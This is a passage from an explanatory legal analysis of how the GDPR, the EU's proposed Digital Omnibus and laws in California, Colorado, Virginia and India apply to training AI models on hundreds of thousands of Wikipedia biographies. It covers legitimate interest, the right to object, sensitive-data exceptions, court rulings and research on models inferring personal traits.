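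The company could reduce the effort by emailing only people who have an official website. Software could send those messages in an afternoon. They would mostly reach politicians, performers and authors, who need the warning least, but that is not a good reason to leave them out. The draft tells organisations to weigh the effort for the dataset as a whole and does not discuss writing to only some people. Everyone else would depend on the public notice, which has to give the source of the data and explain people's rights.

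The most useful of those rights is the right to object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, someone whose data an organisation uses on the ground of legitimate interest can object for reasons relating to their own situation. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

For example, the footballer might write that someone has used his birth date and home town to open a bank account in his name. The company would then have to show a compelling need for his article in particular, which would be hard when it has 499,999 others. The prime minister could object too, but a company whose model answers questions about politics could reasonably reply that it can't leave out the head of the government. The right to object avoids much of the difficulty with a consent rule, under which a politician could veto any use.

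The main weakness of the right to object is timing, because personal data is hard to delete from a trained model. A person who objects before training can have their article removed, but one who objects a month later may get only a filter on the model's answers. A company that takes the right seriously would publish its list of articles and wait some weeks before training.

Pseudonymous editors may also have trouble exercising their rights. Under Article 11, an organisation that cannot identify someone does not have to collect more information just to answer their requests, and several rights do not apply unless the person supplies that information. An editor could prove ownership of an account by posting a message from it, but the company would have to accept that instead of asking for a passport, which would reveal the editor's name.

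### Accuracy and keeping less

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and up to date for the purpose it is used for. An old job title matters less if a company is only teaching a model to arrange facts in sentences than if its chatbot will answer strangers' questions about the person. In the second case, the EDPB expects the developer to consider the accuracy of the model's answers as well as of the training text.

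The board recommends sources that are official, trustworthy and maintained, such as a government register, and advises against "secondary or outdated aggregators". Wikipedia is hard to classify because volunteers maintain it constantly but compile it from what others have published. A dump is at least easy to date, and the company can check a sample by hand. If it found errors in ten articles out of a sample of 500, it could expect about 10,000 articles with errors in the whole corpus. It would then have to decide whether to correct the errors, take a newer dump or use the text only where the errors do no harm.

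Under data minimisation, a company may not collect more data than its purpose requires. It can still build a large dataset, but it must decide what it needs before it starts. Automatic filters can help, but the kind the EDPB recommends looks for personal data by its format, such as telephone or social security numbers, and Wikipedia's editors have already removed most of those. The riskier details in a biography, such as a child's name or a victim's home town, have no set format, so the company would need software that recognises names and a person to check for what it misses.

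### Whether the encyclopedia's exemption reaches the builder

Dataset builders can face stricter rules than Wikipedia, which also publishes the same names without consent, partly because of exemptions for freedom of expression. Article 85 of the GDPR tells EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to exempt journalism and academic, artistic or literary expression from many of the law's rules where necessary. Each country writes its own exemption, so the protection varies.

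The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets journalism broadly. In *Satamedia*, a 2008 ruling on a Finnish tax-data business, it held that an activity can count as journalism if its sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, even if a media company doesn't carry it out. An encyclopedia article about a footballer seems to fit, though a national court could disagree.

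The rest of the Finnish case is less helpful to dataset builders. A magazine had printed the taxable income and assets of about 1.2 million people, roughly a third of the country's taxpayers, and a linked company sent the figures to customers by text message. Although the tax records were public under Finnish law, the Finnish courts decided that publishing them on this scale was not journalism. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the right to free expression. It accepted that journalists' access to such records is in the public interest, but did not think this justified the mass release of raw data without analysis.

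A spreadsheet with the names, birth dates, home towns and jobs of 500,000 people looks a lot like those tax lists. Full articles are a little different, since somebody chose what to include and wrote it up. But the dataset's builder did not do that work, and usually isn't trying to inform the public about the people in it.

In *Google Spain*, the judges thought that a newspaper's publication might benefit from the exemption for journalism, while the search engine that linked to it apparently did not. They looked at what each organisation was doing with the data. By this reasoning, an encyclopedia's exemption does not cover others who re-use its text. The EDPB likewise treats whoever scrapes the data and whoever trains on it as responsible, in principle, for their own use.

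People who build datasets may be able to claim freedom of expression themselves. A historian who publishes a database of post-war footballers with a study of their later careers is probably engaged in academic expression, and some countries would exempt much of that work. Sweden goes further than most. Operators of people-search websites there have used publishing certificates to claim constitutional press protection for whole databases. A company that trains a commercial writing tool on the articles and never shows them to anyone has the weakest claim, because copying them does not express anything.

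### Research

The GDPR has special rules for scientific research, but research is not itself a legal ground for processing personal data. A university that builds a biography corpus still needs one of the six grounds, such as a public task or a legitimate interest, and it must take precautions such as using coded data where the work allows it.

In return, the law relaxes several other duties. Re-using data for research generally counts as compatible with the purpose for which it was first collected. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) restates this rule and clarifies that researchers need not test compatibility case by case. The exception to the duty to notify people is also easier to use. Researchers can refuse a request to erase data if erasing it would make the research impossible or seriously damage it. People can still object to the use of their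 data, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

These rules suit a fixed test set, which loses its value for comparison if its contents keep changing, but they don't excuse carelessness. Removing one footballer from a test set of 73,000 would hardly damage anyone's research, so a researcher who refused his request to be removed would need a better reason than convenience.

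It is less clear when a company's work counts as research. The GDPR's preamble describes research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and every AI laboratory could describe itself in those terms. The European Commission wanted to add a definition of scientific research to the law, but member states dropped it from their first draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The EDPB put guidelines on research out for consultation in April 2026, according to its *Legal basis* page. A developer takes a considerable risk if it calls its model research to collect the data and then sells access to the model.

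### A court in Cologne and a fine in Italy

Very few courts have ruled on whether legitimate interest can justify AI training. In the best-known case, a Cologne court refused in May 2025 to stop Meta from training on Facebook and Instagram posts. The application was urgent, so the judges assessed the law only provisionally.

They found that Meta met all three conditions. Training AI was a legitimate aim. It required large amounts of data that nobody could reliably anonymise in full, so no milder method would have been as effective. The balance favoured Meta because it used only public material that search engines could also find, and it had announced its plans in 2024. Users could also object or make their posts private, and Meta did not use identifiers such as users' names, email addresses and postal addresses.

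Someone building a biography dataset can easily match the first of these steps, but the others take effort. Nobody announced WikiBio to the people in it, the footballer can't set his article to private, and the corpus is full of names. The most useful part of the ruling for a dataset builder is that the judges decided for Meta even though they recognised that posts would include data about other people, some of them children. But those people appeared only incidentally in the posts, whereas a biography corpus consists entirely of people whom somebody else wrote about.

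Italy's data protection authority took a stricter view. In March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from handling Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. The authority told OpenAI to stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training and to rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. It also required OpenAI to give people who did not use ChatGPT, who would include most biography subjects, a way to object to the use of their data.

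In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome reportedly annulled it in 2026.

The annulment removes the most prominent penalty for training without a proper legal basis, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had one, because a court can cancel a fine over procedure or jurisdiction as well as substance. The authority had never ruled out legitimate interest. It objected that OpenAI started before settling on a legal basis, and any builder can avoid that objection by writing the assessment before downloading the dump.

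### The proposed article on AI

The European Commission wants to add a provision on AI training to the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, included a new Article 88c. The article's opening words, as reproduced by the software company SealMetrics, concern processing "necessary for the interests of the controller" when developing or operating AI. Such processing could rely on legitimate interest unless the person's interests were stronger. The safeguards included an unconditional right to object, so a person would not have had to give a reason for objecting.

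Member states disagreed about the proposal for most of a year. Latvia told the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, that it threatened the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. By mid-April the governments had turned against the article altogether, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But MLex reported that a draft of 21 May contained new wording suggesting that AI could rely on legitimate interest, though according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), most of what survived had moved into explanatory passages and future EDPB guidance.

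Supporters of the original text objected to the article's removal. Denmark said in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI without it. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, called the retreat a step in completely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. In September, a leaked draft from the Irish government, which was chairing the talks, restored the article as Article 88bis. The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026.

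*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the text as allowing organisations to use personal data to develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that ground. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to every use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal ground. A separate, narrower exception covers special categories of data, such as health data.

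The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls this "digital expropriation". It argues that the text would automatically assume an overriding interest whenever a company uses data for AI, even data about people who were never its customers, and that the references to safeguards and objections only repeat what the law already requires. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions, argues that by declaring AI development a recognised interest in the leaked draft, legislators would suggest that it is valuable to society and so favour it before the competing interests are weighed. The unions also complain that the draft had lost the Commission's specific protections for children, data minimisation, transparency and objection.

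Supporters see the new rules as a clarification. The industry group EAIF (2026) reads the original article as confirming that AI developers may rely on this ground, as many already do. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who announced the agreement, promised "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Professionals who would have to apply the rules are doubtful. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without prior consent. They work in one industry in one country, and the question was about personal data in general, not encyclopedia text.

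The disagreement is about which of the three conditions the new article would settle. If it settles only the first, as Cornelißen's summary suggests, the French company gains little, because nobody seriously doubted that drafting biographies was a legitimate aim. The company would still have to explain why it needs the names of actors' children and why its interest outweighs the footballer's. If courts also come to read the article as a presumption about the balance of interests, as noyb expects, the footballer would lose what is otherwise a close case. The wording Cornelißen describes supports the first reading, but the unions reasonably argue that a special mention in the law tends to influence the people who apply it.

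The change to the right to object is more concrete. The footballer could have had his article removed just by asking under the Commission's version, but under the Council's he would have to give reasons relating to his own situation, as he does now. noyb is right that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing for someone in his position.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both may be correct, since the German government's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Its political groups were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero,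 2026), and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament, Council and Commission then have to agree on a single text. Until they do, a company that wants to use half a million biographies must justify this under the present law.

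## Sensitive attributes: stated, made public and inferred

Legitimate interest, if the French company can establish it, covers only part of what half a million biographies contain. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data. These are data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify people. A builder who copies a biography that mentions any of these needs both an ordinary legal ground and one of the article's ten exceptions.

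The list omits some of the things people would most like to keep private, such as debts, a home address and having been a victim of crime. These are sensitive attributes in the everyday sense, because disclosing them can do harm. The list also omits gender, age and nationality.

### Statements, labels and deductions

A footballer's article might state that he has Parkinson's disease. A prime minister's infobox lists their party in a field that software can read without processing the article's sentences. A reader may infer a pseudonymous editor's religion from hundreds of edits to articles on the parishes of one diocese, even though the editor's user page doesn't mention religion.

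A builder can delete a sentence or a label, but not a trait that a reader only infers. Labels omit details that a sentence can include, such as who reported an illness and when. An article is either in the category "People with Parkinson's disease" or not, but software can list everyone in that category within seconds.

Wikipedia's policy on living people is stricter about labels for this reason. Editors may put a living person in a category for a religion or sexual orientation only if the person has publicly identified with it and reliable sources show that it is relevant to their public life or notability. The same rule applies to infoboxes and lists. Editors may categorize someone as a criminal only if the person was convicted over an incident relevant to their notability and no court has overturned the conviction. They may categorize someone by illness without the person's own statement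 if the sources are good enough.

In 2016 Wikipedia editors removed the fields for religion and ethnicity from the standard infobox for people. WikiBio's text dates from September 2015, so its tables can still contain them. Devinney and colleagues' multilingual corpus includes each article's categories along with its text. Wikidata has fields for political party, religion, ethnic group, medical condition, sexual orientation and criminal convictions. Its instructions for the sexual orientation field call for an unambiguous statement by the person or, after the person's death, wide agreement among historians.

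### Exceptions, and the separate rule on convictions

Most of the ten exceptions in Article 9 cover matters unrelated to datasets, such as medical care, employment law, emergencies and legal claims. Explicit consent would work, but few dataset builders can get it from everyone in the data. The research exception depends on an EU or national law with suitable safeguards, so it may cover a university in one country but not in another. A private company can usually rely only on the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public".

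Under Article 10 of the GDPR, organisations may use data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Article 10 has no exception for facts that the person made public. Even if an offender publishes a memoir about prison, a company still needs a law that permits it to copy the conviction into a dataset. French law gives that permission mainly to courts, public bodies and people pursuing their own legal claims, so a company in France has no obvious right to copy an offender's sentence from an encyclopedia article about the crime.

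Lawyers generally read Article 10 as protecting people accused or convicted of offences, so the victim has to rely on Article 9 for her injuries and on the ordinary rules for everything else.

### What counts as made public

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the exception in July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority (case C-252/21). Meta had been combining Facebook accounts with data about users' visits to other websites and apps, which could include dating services or political party websites. The court held that the exception applies only if the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data available to the general public. Visiting a site does not meet that test. Clicking "like" or filling in a form meets it only if the person had already chosen, through settings they understood, to show the information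 to an unlimited number of people.

The prime minister's party affiliation clearly falls under the exception for information that people have made public themselves, because the prime minister stood for election under the party's name, which was printed on the ballot paper. The exception does not cover everything about the prime minister's politics. If a newspaper found an old membership card from a rival party, the prime minister did not make that membership public, and a dataset builder would need another exception to copy it.

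Whether the footballer made his illness public depends on who told the newspaper. He did if he gave an interview about his diagnosis to raise money for a charity, but not if a former team-mate mentioned it to a reporter, even if everyone in his town has read the story. The dataset builder has to be able to prove that the exception applies. The evidence would be in the source cited in a footnote, and most datasets leave footnotes out. The company in France should leave such sentences out unless it checks their sources first.

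The exception does not cover information about the victim's injuries, because she did not choose to make it public. It reached the newspapers through a trial, where she had to answer questions or a doctor described the injuries. If she gave an interview ten years later, the exception would cover what she said in it but not the rest of the medical evidence.

A second ruling on the exception, in October 2024, limited how companies can use sensitive data about a person who has mentioned the sensitive fact in public (case C-446/21). Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had said he was gay during a livestreamed panel discussion in Vienna, but had never put it on his Facebook profile. Meta had been showing him advertisements aimed at gay men, using data about his activity outside Facebook. The judges accepted that he might have manifestly made his orientation public, but held that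 the remark did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, collected from partner websites and apps, to target advertisements at him.

The ruling restricts a dataset builder less than it restricted Meta, because the builder copies the remark without collecting new data around it. It matters more for later uses of the data. If the footballer discussed his diagnosis in an interview, for example, a company could not rely on that interview to justify combining the diagnosis with other facts to estimate how far the disease had advanced.

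The exception also requires that the person concerned did the publishing. If an actor tells a magazine that their child is autistic, the child has not made that public, so relying on the exception for the child's data would be risky. A pseudonymous editor who displays a badge supporting a political party on their user page makes that opinion public, but only under the username. Anyone who adds the editor's legal name reveals a link between the name and the opinion that the editor never published.

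### Facts that reveal other facts

In August 2022 the same court decided that data can belong to a special category even if it never mentions one (case C-184/20). Lithuania required the heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each declarant's spouse or partner. The judges held that publishing the name was processing special category data, because anyone could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

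Taken literally, the ruling means that nearly every "spouse" field in WikiBio counts as data about sexual orientation. The same reasoning could cover other fields, since a surname may suggest ethnic origin and a school may suggest religion. Later judgments have not narrowed the ruling. In October 2024 the court held that an online pharmacy's orders are health data even though the customer might be buying the medicine for somebody else (case C-21/23). In the Meta case it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to find it out. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited Article 9 to data that reveals a trait directly, but the European Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal.

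A rule that covers almost every biography would be hard to enforce, and regulators are unlikely to pursue a company for naming a prime minister's spouse in its dataset. The ruling matters most when an inference could hurt someone. For example, a sentence naming a footballer's male partner, taken from the acknowledgements of a local history book, could reveal something he has told only his friends.

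The Meta judgment sets a harsher rule for bulk downloads. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block, and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole block if even one sensitive item has no exception. A single reported illness could therefore make it unlawful to collect a file of 500,000 biographies. Companies could avoid this by sorting the articles before keeping them, or by finding a reason the rule applies to them less strictly.

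### What models can infer

The best-known early experiment on inference is *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They asked language models to guess eight traits of 520 Reddit users from their comments, including location, age, income and relationship status. One user had complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city. Overall, GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses about 95%. It cost roughly a hundredth as much as human researchers with a search engine and took a 240th of the time.

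GPT-4 is now several generations old, so those figures are weak evidence of the limits of present models. The study showed that a model can combine small clues, but none of the eight traits is a special category, so it did not measure how well a model can infer a person's religion or illness.

More recent work has automated inference further and tested it on harder material. In 2025 Du and colleagues described AutoProfiler, in which four AI agents gather a pseudonymous user's public posts, extract personal details and assemble a profile. In 2026 Oh and colleagues showed that a model can infer personal details from masked court judgments, and Staufer and Morehouse showed that GPT-4o can guess some traits from a name alone.

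People are poor judges of what their own writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people in the United States what a model could infer from short texts. The participants did little better than chance, and when they rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded only 28% of the time. This weakens any claim that someone has "manifestly" published a trait that a model infers from their writing, because people cannot intend to publish what they don't know their writing reveals.

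Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on encyclopedia articles. Inference should be harder than with forum posts because the articles are less conversational, although their many mentions of schools, parents, charities and places of burial should help.

When a trait is uncommon, even a model that seems accurate will mostly flag people who don't have it. Suppose that 2% of the people in 10,000 biographies have a certain trait, and that a model is right 90% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. It flags 180 of the 200 people with the trait, and also 980 of the 9,800 without it, so more than five in six of the people it flags don't have the trait. Such a model could expose a person's illness or wrongly attribute one to somebody healthy. Article 9 covers both cases, because it applies whether or not the information is true.

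Cleaning the text does little to stop a model from inferring sensitive attributes. A dataset builder who removed every school, parish and charity from the footballer's article would be left with only his clubs and birth year. It is more practical to train the model to refuse to guess a named private person's health, faith or orientation.

### The search engine ruling

Search engines faced the problem of bulk collection first, because an index of the web inevitably includes sensitive pages. In *GC and Others* (case C-136/17), four people in France asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. One link led to a satirical video about a politician's private life. Others led to an article describing a man as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology, reports of a criminal investigation that ended without a trial for the person concerned, and reports of a conviction for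 sexual assaults on children.

The Court of Justice held in September 2019 that the rules on special categories of data and convictions apply to search engines. Google could index hardly anything if it had to obey them in full, so the court applied the prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the duty begins when someone asks for a link to be removed. The operator must then check whether an exception applies or whether internet users' right to information makes the link strictly necessary. For old criminal proceedings, it must at least arrange the results to reflect the current legal position.

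The Cologne court that in 2025 allowed Meta to train on Facebook posts applied similar reasoning. It took the view that when a user's post includes sensitive data about a third person, the prohibition takes effect only after that person asks for removal. This rule would greatly favor anyone building a dataset of biographies, since hardly anyone described in it knows to ask.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping require much more. Under them, a developer may rely on the ruling only if it can show that four conditions hold:

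1. The processing has relevant similarities to what a search engine does.
2. It includes special categories only incidentally and residually, and never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and how far, the material contains such data, and so to avoid collecting it.
4. The developer takes the measures within its power to prevent the data from spreading.

The board defines "incidental and residual" as processing that the developer does not intend but will happen to some extent despite measures to prevent it. It stresses that the ruling is not a general exemption. The fourth condition includes at least the measures below, and the right-hand column shows how they apply to the company in France.

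| Stage | Measures in the EDPB's draft | For a biography corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria, filter out special categories, and exclude sites that by their nature contain them | Leave out "Personal life" sections and categories for faith, orientation and illness |
| After collection | Delete such data immediately, or as soon as anyone identifies it, and on a plausible request | Search the text for illnesses and religions, and remove the footballer's diagnosis if he writes in |
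| During development | Prevent extraction, test resistance to privacy attacks, and filter answers | Ask the model about the health and beliefs of a sample of people from the corpus |
| In use | Monitor answers constantly, improve the filters, and consider machine unlearning as methods improve | Block guesses about private people, and add a filter whenever one gets through |

Deletion requests are a small part of this, so under the draft the developer, rather than the people in the data, does most of the work.

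### Whether a biography corpus can qualify

Incidental data is easiest to imagine in a crawl of the whole web, where a developer who wants ordinary prose also collects a patient's blog. The company in France, however, chose its articles because they describe people's lives, which include illnesses, marriages and beliefs. It could reply that it wanted information about careers, not health, but how convincing that is depends on the data.

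The argument that sensitive data was collected incidentally hardly works for politicians, because a builder who selects them knows in advance that nearly every article will give a party. But the company doesn't need the search engine ruling here, because the politicians made their parties public themselves. The same is true of the office-holders and candidates whose parties *StaleBench* collected on purpose. The traumas and legal troubles in *PPU-Bench* aren't incidental either, but much of that material came from people other than the subject.

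The claim that sensitive data in a corpus is residual is much stronger after a serious attempt to remove it. If one in ten of the articles about the 449,000 less well-known people in the corpus states an illness, a religion or another special category, that is about 45,000 articles. If software finds 95% of them, about 2,250 remain, and these are plausibly residual. If the company ran no filter, all 45,000 would remain because it had not tried to remove them, and the EDPB's definition would not cover them.

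The third condition is harder to meet for a dataset built from Wikipedia than for a web crawl. Wikipedia's categories and Wikidata's fields already show which articles mention a religion or a medical condition, so a builder can hardly say that it is impossible to assess what the file contains. The labels also make most of the material easy to remove. The condition still applies to sentences that no category records, and to everything that a reader or model might deduce.

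The first condition is the most open to argument. A chatbot that answers questions about a named person is quite similar to a search engine, much more so than a tool that only learns how biographies are worded. The second tool poses less risk to the people in the text, yet a strict regulator could deny it the benefit of the ruling. The EDPB evidently thinks that scraping for AI training can be similar enough, but it leaves the question to be decided case by case.

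If the draft becomes final in this form, the sensible course for the company is to keep the party affiliations of serving politicians, remove everything else it can find in the special categories, and treat only what it misses as residual. Leaving out the articles or passages about the victim and the child would avoid the hardest cases. Convictions need separate treatment, because no law authorises the company to use them.

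### The proposed exception for AI

The Digital Omnibus would turn a version of this reasoning into law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding two exceptions to the ten in Article 9, one for AI development and one for biometric identity checks. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, narrowed the AI exception in its compromise text of 21 May 2026 to "incidental and residual processing" while developing or operating an AI system or model.

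The developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting special categories of data. If it found some in its training, testing or validation data, it would have to erase them. If erasure were impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, it could keep the data but would have to prevent the system from using it in answers or passing it to others. It would also have to check regularly that the measures work, and document the results throughout the system's life.

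The new exception covers testing, while the EDPB's draft deals with data for training, so a company that used the footballer's article only as a test question would come under the exception too. The exception also drops the EDPB's requirement that the work resemble a search engine's, which is the hardest condition for biography corpora to meet.

According to the recitals of a February 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, the proposed exception should not apply where special categories of data are necessary for the purpose of the processing. A company that needs such data would have to rely on one of the ten existing exceptions. For example, software that learns to write about politicians needs data on their party membership, so its developer would still depend on the politicians having made that membership public.

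The recital gives re-engineering a trained model as an example of disproportionate effort. Deleting a line from a text file takes little effort, so a dataset builder who finds the footballer's diagnosis would almost always have to erase it. Permission to keep data but suppress it would mainly benefit developers whose models have already memorised it. The proposal does not change Article 10, so the exception would still not cover convictions.

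Governments and commentators disagree about whether AI should have a separate exception. Latvia's complaint to the Council of the EU about neutrality between technologies also covered this exception. According to a slide in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for a clearer scope in February 2026. A Council Presidency note then proposed the limit to incidental and residual data in April. Truth on the Market had recommended adopting the exception as a practical way to let training continue.

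ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) calls the Council's version noticeably better than the Commission's, but objects that it leaves terms such as "disproportionate effort" undefined. It also points out that read strictly, the present law would make large-scale training permanently unlawful, since no filter is perfect. That is the best argument for some exception. It is a weaker argument for a generous one, because a developer who has filtered carefully will have little left to excuse.

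The package could also have changed which data counts as sensitive. The Commission wanted information not to count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person. CED (2026), which represents European dentists, warned that a company could then analyse, sell or train on health records without following the strict rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments decided to keep the existing definition of personal data. According to Cornelißen, part of the idea returns in a new article on pseudonymised data. That article would change little for biographies, because their originals are online.

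Governments kept the exception in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, but only in the narrow form that covers leftover data. Like the rest of the package, it is not yet law.

### Sensitive fields and measuring bias

A serious argument for keeping sensitive attributes in datasets is that nobody can measure unfair treatment of a group without knowing who belongs to it. If a model invents crimes more often for people of one religion, an auditor can't detect this in data with every mention of religion removed. Removing sensitive attributes doesn't make the model fair either, since it can still infer them from names, schools and places.

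BOLD, a dataset that Dhamala and colleagues released in 2021 to measure bias in language models, contains the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences about profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. Researchers have a model finish each sentence and compare the tone of the results across groups. Many of the openings on gender and race name real people.

The most common comparison, between women and men, doesn't raise the problem, because gender is not a special category, but comparisons by ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation do. Invented people work well for some of these audits. For example, a researcher can write two biographies that differ only in the subject's religion and see whether the model describes them differently. But testing whether a model makes more mistakes about real members of a minority requires real names and real labels.

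Auditing a model for differences in accuracy between groups requires far fewer people with labelled sensitive attributes than a training corpus contains. With the usual statistical thresholds, detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% for one group to 75% for another takes about 1,100 people per group, or 6,600 for six groups. Many of them could be public figures who have spoken about their own faith, volunteers or people who have died. It is harder to find substitutes for obscure living people, about whom models make the most mistakes.

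A new Article 4a in the EU's AI Act allows developers to deliberately use special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. ztfr.eu lists strict conditions for this. Developers may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work as well. They must replace names with codes, control access, keep the data from third parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed to use it. The ordinary rules of the GDPR still apply.

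Few people object to that aim, and the dispute in the negotiations was over how many systems the permission should cover. It originally covered high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the Commission wanted to extend it to other systems and to the organisations that use them. The EU's data protection authorities feared that an exception for rare cases would become routine. Supporters of the extension replied that bias also occurs outside high-risk systems, and that the organisations using a system often see it first. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that governments restored the requirement of strict necessity in their negotiating position. Parliament approved the amendments to the AI Act in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and they came into force in July.

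The ban on sharing with third parties conflicts with researchers' normal practice of publishing a test set so that others can repeat the result. A public file pairing living people's names with their religions would break the ban and help anyone who wanted to find members of a religion. An auditor can instead keep the labels in a separate file, with codes in place of names, publish the method and the error rate for each group, and let a second team repeat the test under the same restrictions. Measuring bias is therefore a reason to keep a small, closed set of labels for a limited time, but not to leave the footballer's diagnosis in half a million training texts.

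## How other legal systems treat publicly available personal data

The French company needs a legal ground for every biography it copies, because the GDPR has no general exemption for facts that are already public. A company in California could ignore the state's main privacy law for most of the same text. Other countries' laws lie between these two. Some depend only on where the information appeared, while others also depend on who put it there, which matters a great deal for biographies written by volunteers.

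To compare the laws, suppose the footballer and the crime victim live in each place in turn, and a company there trains a model on Wikipedia's text about them. Suppose also that Wikipedia's editors took the footballer's details from newspapers and football yearbooks.

### California and other US states

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig review the federal laws that protect particular kinds of data, such as records held by banks, schools and hospitals. Few of these would affect a company that copies an encyclopedia. The rules on children's online privacy, for example, cover information that a website collects from a child, and the actor's child gave Wikipedia no information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if the data is public, for instance if a company promised to remove names and then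 kept them.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to see and delete what a business holds about them. It applies only to for-profit companies that are large or deal heavily in personal data, so a university that built a biography corpus would not have to comply. It also excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) shows that this means three kinds of information:

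1. Information lawfully made available from government records.
2. Information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe is lawfully available to the public, either from the person or "from widely distributed media".
3. Information from somebody to whom the person disclosed it, if the person did not restrict it to a specific audience.

The Act does not define "widely distributed media", but the phrase very likely covers Wikipedia and the newspapers it cites. A volunteer-written biography therefore qualifies, even though the footballer had no part in it. He could not make the company delete his article. Nor could he have a sentence about his Parkinson's disease deleted, even if it came from a former team-mate's remark to a reporter, because California does not treat public information as sensitive either.

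The victim's name is exempt too, if the newspapers published it lawfully. If a court had ordered them to withhold it and the company knew this, the company could hardly claim a reasonable basis for believing that the publication was lawful. The Act separately excludes "lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern", which reflects American free speech law. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the damages awarded to a woman after a newspaper reported her rape and printed her full name. Florida law forbade naming her, but the reporter had copied the name from a police report that the sheriff's department had left in its pressroom.

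The 2025 bill would have deleted the third kind of information and the reference to a business's reasonable belief. It stopped in committee on 13 August 2026, so the broad definition remains in place.

California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that inferences a business draws about someone are personal information even if they come from public sources, so the exemption does not cover them. A company that estimated the footballer's health from his article would have to tell him the result if he asked, but would not have to show him the article. The exemption also weakens a California AI transparency law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data includes personal information as the privacy act defines it, so a developer that had used half a million Wikipedia biographies could probably answer "no".

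Virginia's law also exempts information from widely distributed media. Colorado's exemption is narrower and covers only government records and information that a company reasonably believes "the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public". A birth date from a yearbook is still personal data there unless the footballer published it himself, and he could ask a larger company to delete it. Even Colorado requires no legal ground for collecting ordinary data, and it requires consent only for sensitive data, such as the victim's injuries.

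### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 does not apply to personal data "made or caused to be made publicly available" by the person it concerns, or by someone "under an obligation under any law" in India to publish it. The Act gives the example of a woman who reveals her personal data on social media while blogging her views.

A Wikipedia biography does not qualify as a whole, because its editors are not the people they write about and have no legal duty to publish. Some of the facts in it may qualify, because the exemption seems to apply to a fact regardless of which copy is used. If the footballer gives his birth date on his own website, a company can probably use it even if it copied the date from Wikipedia. What he told a newspaper in an interview is probably exempt as well, since he caused it to become public. An Indian prime minister's assets are exempt under the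 legal-duty condition, because election candidates must declare them in sworn statements that the Election Commission publishes.

The victim's name would be exempt only if she had published it herself or a law required someone else to publish it. A court judgment might meet the second condition, although Indian law forbids naming the victims of rape and certain other sexual offences. A newspaper report would not meet it, because the newspaper had no legal duty to print her name.

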